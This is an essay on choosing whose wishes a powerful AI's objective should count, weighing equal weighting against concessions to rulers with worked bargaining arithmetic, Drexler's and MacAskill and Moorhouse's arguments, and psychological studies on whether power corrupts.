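Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a practical argument for counting every living person equally. Before the AI has worked out what anyone would want, no one has a good way to persuade others that their own wishes should count for more than someone else's. Equal weight is the obvious arrangement for everyone to agree on without a fight. A reader replied that equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the reader argued, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to defect.

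### Keeping everyone's rank

One of Goetz's readers suggested such a compromise in 2010. The AI would satisfy everyone's non-positional wishes as fully as it could, and keep the existing order wherever people compete for position. The ruler would get his heart treated and his subjects would get good hospitals, but they would still have to obey him.

The table compares this compromise with two alternatives, using invented numbers for welfare per year. Comfort is worth at most 1 unit, ruling is worth 2, and being ruled lowers each subject's welfare by 0.5.

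| Arrangement | Ruler | Each subject |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, and life goes on as now | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| The AI provides comforts and keeps the ranks | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| The AI counts everyone equally, and the ruler loses his throne | 1 | 1 |

Everyone does better under the compromise than with no agreement. The ruler loses 1.5 units under equal weighting, so he would block that weighting if he could. His subjects would give up half a unit each to win his consent, and a subject who hopes to rule would also give up that hope.

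The table makes the compromise look better than it is because it covers only one year. Without an agreement, the ruler will probably die before he is seventy, and his successor may be better or may fall to a revolt. An AI that cured his heart condition and guaranteed his rank would remove the most reliable limit on his rule, which is his death.

The ruler's alternatives may also differ from those in the table. The reader who proposed the compromise later said that the realistic alternative to an egalitarian AI was an AI that served only some people, not life as it is now. If the ruler were certain he could build one for himself, he would get at least 3 units and have no reason to accept less. If he had to fight for it and would get nothing if he lost, he would do better to accept equal weighting unless his chance of winning was above one in three. Another participant thought that powerful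 people might prefer equal weighting to dying at the end of a natural lifespan. A third imagined someone finishing the AI before the powerful paid attention, so that dictators would wake up one morning without their power. That seems much less likely now that governments follow AI closely.

Some kinds of rank place little burden on other people. The ruler could keep his title and walk first in processions without governing, as several European monarchs do. The compromise heavily burdens his subjects only if his rank includes the right to be obeyed.

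### Gains too large to fight over

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler offers a more hopeful reason to expect agreement. He argues that when AI is expected to increase resources enormously, getting a decent share matters much more than getting the largest one.

Like the first formula for the ruler's comfort, his model uses a logarithm to measure the value of resources. Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources. One of them can settle for half of the larger total or try to seize 90% of it. The last column shows the risk of failure above which the attempt is a bad bet, assuming failure leaves the country with what it has now.

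| Growth in total resources | Gain from taking half | Gain from taking 90% | Risk that makes seizure a bad bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

Greed more than doubles the country's gain if growth is modest, but adds less than a tenth if growth is thousandfold. In the second case, even a small risk of failure makes the attempt unwise. A war could also leave the country much worse off than it is now, which strengthens Drexler's point.

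Drexler acknowledges that the argument depends on leaders seeing the whole increase at once. If the increase comes as ten successive doublings instead, resources still grow about a thousandfold, but each doubling is worth only 0.69 to a country that takes half. Taking 90% of the new total after the first doubling would add another 0.59, so greed would be nearly as tempting as it is with modest growth.

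Drexler thinks abundance can ease competition for status to some extent, because everyone could have a high standard of living despite huge differences in wealth. But he calls the value people place on power over others a remaining problem. A ruler's country could become a thousand times richer without giving him one more subject. Drexler also believes that countries with unequal resources could defend themselves securely against one another. That would help with rulers who hold on to power out of fear, but not with those who enjoy ruling.

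### Which bargains can people make?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask when people with different values could reach a very good future by bargaining. They expect the largest gains when people want different things. For example, people with ordinary tastes could have the Milky Way, while utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible could have all the other galaxies within reach. A single arrangement might also suit both sides. For instance, people who value pleasure and people who value wisdom could build a society whose members have plenty of both.

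Bargains are harder when people want the same thing for incompatible purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both value worship but worship different gods, and who may gain less from trading with each other than with an environmentalist. A ruler and his subjects have a similar problem because both want to direct the subjects' lives, so no arrangement gives both sides everything they want. The ruler might still give up his power in exchange for something else, such as a longer life.

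If people who hold power would accept such an objective, the timing of the bargain matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people may settle for little while they still lack goods that matter a great deal to them, but become harder to satisfy once they are very rich. A ruler's subjects should therefore make their offer while he still needs something important, such as a heart surgeon. If he gets the benefits of AI before negotiating, they will have little left to offer him.

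The two writers also warn that any bargain depends heavily on who has power and on what happens if talks fail. If only a few people have power, they are less likely to include anyone with the right moral views.

### A moon for everyone

Perhaps ordinary people don't need a bargain, because the powerful could look after them at almost no cost. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander tries to calm well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear becoming a permanent underclass. He notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Alexander writes that even if a few AI owners ended up with everything, the worst case for his readers would be owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

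He is partly joking, but the arithmetic is correct. If one owner controlled a single galaxy of 100 billion stars, a tenth of it would be 10 billion stars, more than one for every person alive.

*on owning galaxies* disputes the assumption that today's property rights would survive transformative AI, so that shares in an AI company could one day buy a galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But even 6% of a galaxy is 6 billion stars, so stinginess alone would not leave anyone poor.

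A participant in a 2026 online discussion made a stronger objection. Powerful people have urges besides charity, including the urge to dominate others, and vast wealth would pay for that too. Some powerless people would end up in pleasant zones run by charitable owners, but many others would end up in zones run by someone less kind. The participant expected large differences in power to produce more harm than charity.

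The discussion took place under *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, a post arguing that Anthropic should put more emphasis on making its AI accept human correction. According to the post, elections used to be a rough guide to who would win a civil war, but once people have no military value, what they want will matter only if whoever rules cares about it.

The objection exposes a gap in the moon argument. Once machines do the policing, ruling people may take as few resources as feeding them, so an owner could spend 1% of a galaxy on gifts and another 1% on running the recipients' lives. The recipients would gain little from a free moon if the owner did not let them move there. The moon argument therefore works only if people can refuse an owner's orders and leave, which wealth alone does not guarantee.

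The claim that harm would outweigh charity has less support. In Gidseg's money game, subjects who only helped their partner outnumbered those who only harmed them. But the subjects were students with a few dollars to spend, so the result is a poor guide to how people who had fought their way to control of a galaxy would behave.

The post's author replied that modern states already keep alive many people they don't need, such as welfare recipients and criminals. This is some evidence of restraint, but those people live in societies where officials and soldiers can still refuse orders and voters may worry about needing welfare themselves. The author also argued that, in the near term, the benefits of AI would probably matter more than its use in power struggles, because people who grow rich by selling useful things also benefit their customers. An AI that accepts correction would also give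 people a chance to fix mistakes in its values.

The objector ranked a fairly equal distribution of power first, control by moral AIs second, and control by powerful people with obedient AIs third. Another participant was unsure about this order, because a small group of powerful people might be more rational than the public and would find it easier to coordinate. This participant also said that if everyone had equal power, they might go mad together as AIs manipulated them. The objector answered that powerful people are especially likely to drift from good values, because power corrupts.

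### Does power make people crueller?

Another participant thought that power had historically made people sadistic, citing Robespierre. In 1791 he asked the French assembly to abolish the death penalty, and by 1794 he was a leading member of the committee that directed the Terror. But France was by then fighting foreign armies and revolts at home, so fear may explain the change as well as power does. The participant also noted that many regimes are much crueller than they need to be. That could be because cruel people are better at seizing power, or because rulers who can't tell who is disloyal punish everyone they suspect.

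Experiments that assign power at random can separate its effects from the character of those who seek it. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had business students supervise fictitious workers who all performed equally well. Compared with students who could only persuade the workers, those who could change their pay or fire them tried to influence them more often, rated their work lower and wanted more distance from them. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers or more freedom of choice more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Leaders who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but power affected them too.

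These studies found contempt and greed, which are different from cruelty. *The destructive nature of power without status* (Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, 2012) comes closer to testing cruelty. Participants chose tasks for a partner, some demeaning, such as barking like a dog. Those who had power over the partner but a role that others looked down on chose the most demeaning tasks. Power with a respected role did not have this effect.

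The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, is weak evidence of how power affects people, because the organizers had coached the guards, as Thibault Le Texier showed in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). Power also affects people differently. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it mattered a lot.

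Power often makes people more selfish and less attentive to others, but the evidence that it makes them enjoy hurting people is weak. Both effects might be stronger over decades of unchecked rule, which no experiment can test. The compromise of 2010 would make that kind of rule impossible to challenge.

### Rewards for threats and cravings

Concessions to the powerful also change how people behave before the AI exists. If people who can obstruct the project are given more weight, they are rewarded for becoming more dangerous. Giving more weight to stronger wishes creates a similar problem, because it rewards people who exaggerate or cultivate a craving for power.

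A simple bargaining rule shows how threats pay. Two sides divide 100 units, and each gets what it would have without an agreement plus half of whatever is left. If *a* and *b* are what the sides would have without an agreement, the first side gets

*a* + (100 − *a* − *b*) / 2 = 50 + (*a* − *b*) / 2

When neither side would have anything without a deal, they get 50 each. If the first side spends 10 units on a weapon that would make the other lose 40 should talks fail, *b* becomes −40. The first side then gets 70, or 60 after paying for the weapon, and the other side gets 30. This gives the other side a reason to buy a weapon too. If both are armed, they get 50 each again, but each keeps only 40 after paying for the weapon.

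MacAskill and Moorhouse regard threats as a serious danger to the futures they hope people can reach through trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Sometimes the people threatened will refuse, and the person who made the threat will carry it out. If great suffering counts for more than great happiness, even a few such cases could destroy most of the value of the future. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose much of what they have to people who make them.

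The ruler's refusal to sell his component is not obviously a threat in this sense, because it would leave the AI's designers no worse off than if he had never existed. A shopkeeper who won't sell has not harmed anyone either. If the ruler promised to bomb their laboratory, that would be a threat, because the bombing would leave them worse off than if he had never existed. But his control of the component depends on power that his subjects never agreed to, so they could reasonably deny that the component is his to withhold.

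Even a procedure that looks fair can reward people for planning to do harm. In one version of extrapolated volition, representatives of each person's wishes negotiate, and if they fail to agree, the AI picks one person at random and obeys that person alone. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people really want everyone else to suffer, and could make life 100 times as bad as anyone else could make it good. Without an agreement, everyone else can expect at best

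0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would therefore do better to give the hostile 1% all the resources in exchange for a promise not to hurt anyone. The hypothetical ruler is not a sadist, but the others would concede more to keep the AI from choosing him if his rule would be harsher.

### Rules that leave less to gain

One remedy is to give everyone the same limited amount of influence to divide among their wishes. Arbital describes this as a way for a minority that cares strongly about animals to protect them from a majority that cares little. It also removes most of the benefit of exaggeration, since people who claim to care intensely about everything get no more influence. But it does not protect people from large groups. If the servant and 100 villagers each have 100 points, she can put all of hers toward her freedom, and the villagers can still outweigh her by using a little over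 1 point each.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a post about Cederborg's objection, proposes giving each person a meaningful say over whether the AI adopts preferences about that person. The villagers' wish to command the servant is about her, so she would have a say in whether it counted, no matter how many villagers shared it. If people could block a plan to hurt them, the person who made the plan could no longer demand something in return for leaving them alone.

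Arbital also describes a check against the possibility that most people would happily own artificial people as slaves. The AI would work out a plan based on everyone's wishes. The people who helped create the AI would then vote on the plan through their extrapolated wishes, with larger contributors having more votes. If they rejected it, the AI would make a new plan that left out anyone who, given unchecked power, would act without concern for others. If they rejected that too, the AI would shut down. Anyone who complained about being left out would have to explain why acting without concern for others is wrong only when someone else does it.

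This could exclude all of the ruler's wishes, even his wish for a working heart, which would give him a strong reason to resist. Ignoring only his wish to rule would give him less to fear. The vote also gives extra influence to the people who paid for or built the AI, some of whom may want power themselves.

Designers could instead announce a fixed rule before bargaining starts. It might count everyone equally, give no weight to wishes to rule people without their consent, and make no exceptions for people who threaten the project. Nobody would then gain by exaggerating or cultivating a craving for power. People would also have no reason to make threats if they believed the designers would never give in.

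But somebody has to agree to the rule first, and the ruler knows what he would lose by it. He could use his component to influence the rule. He could also ask for an exception by describing his love of power as a concern for order or tradition.

Participants in another online discussion disagreed about whether powerful people would ever accept giving everyone equal weight. One expected a few powerful people to negotiate shares among themselves, and knew of no bargain that had ever counted everyone in the world equally. Another thought simple rules had an advantage because people could check whether an AI's instructions followed them, and that arguing over complicated shares could end in a race to build the AI first. Both may be right, since powerful people may still prefer to race even if equal weight is the easiest rule to agree on.

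If the designers have to make a concession, they can limit the damage by choosing its form. They could offer the ruler safety, medical treatment and a comfortable retirement, but no subjects. They could also limit the offer to people who already held power on some past date, so that nobody would gain by raising an army to qualify. The cutoff works only if people believe there will be no second offer, and anyone who saw the ruler given a concession in exchange for his component would have reason to doubt that.
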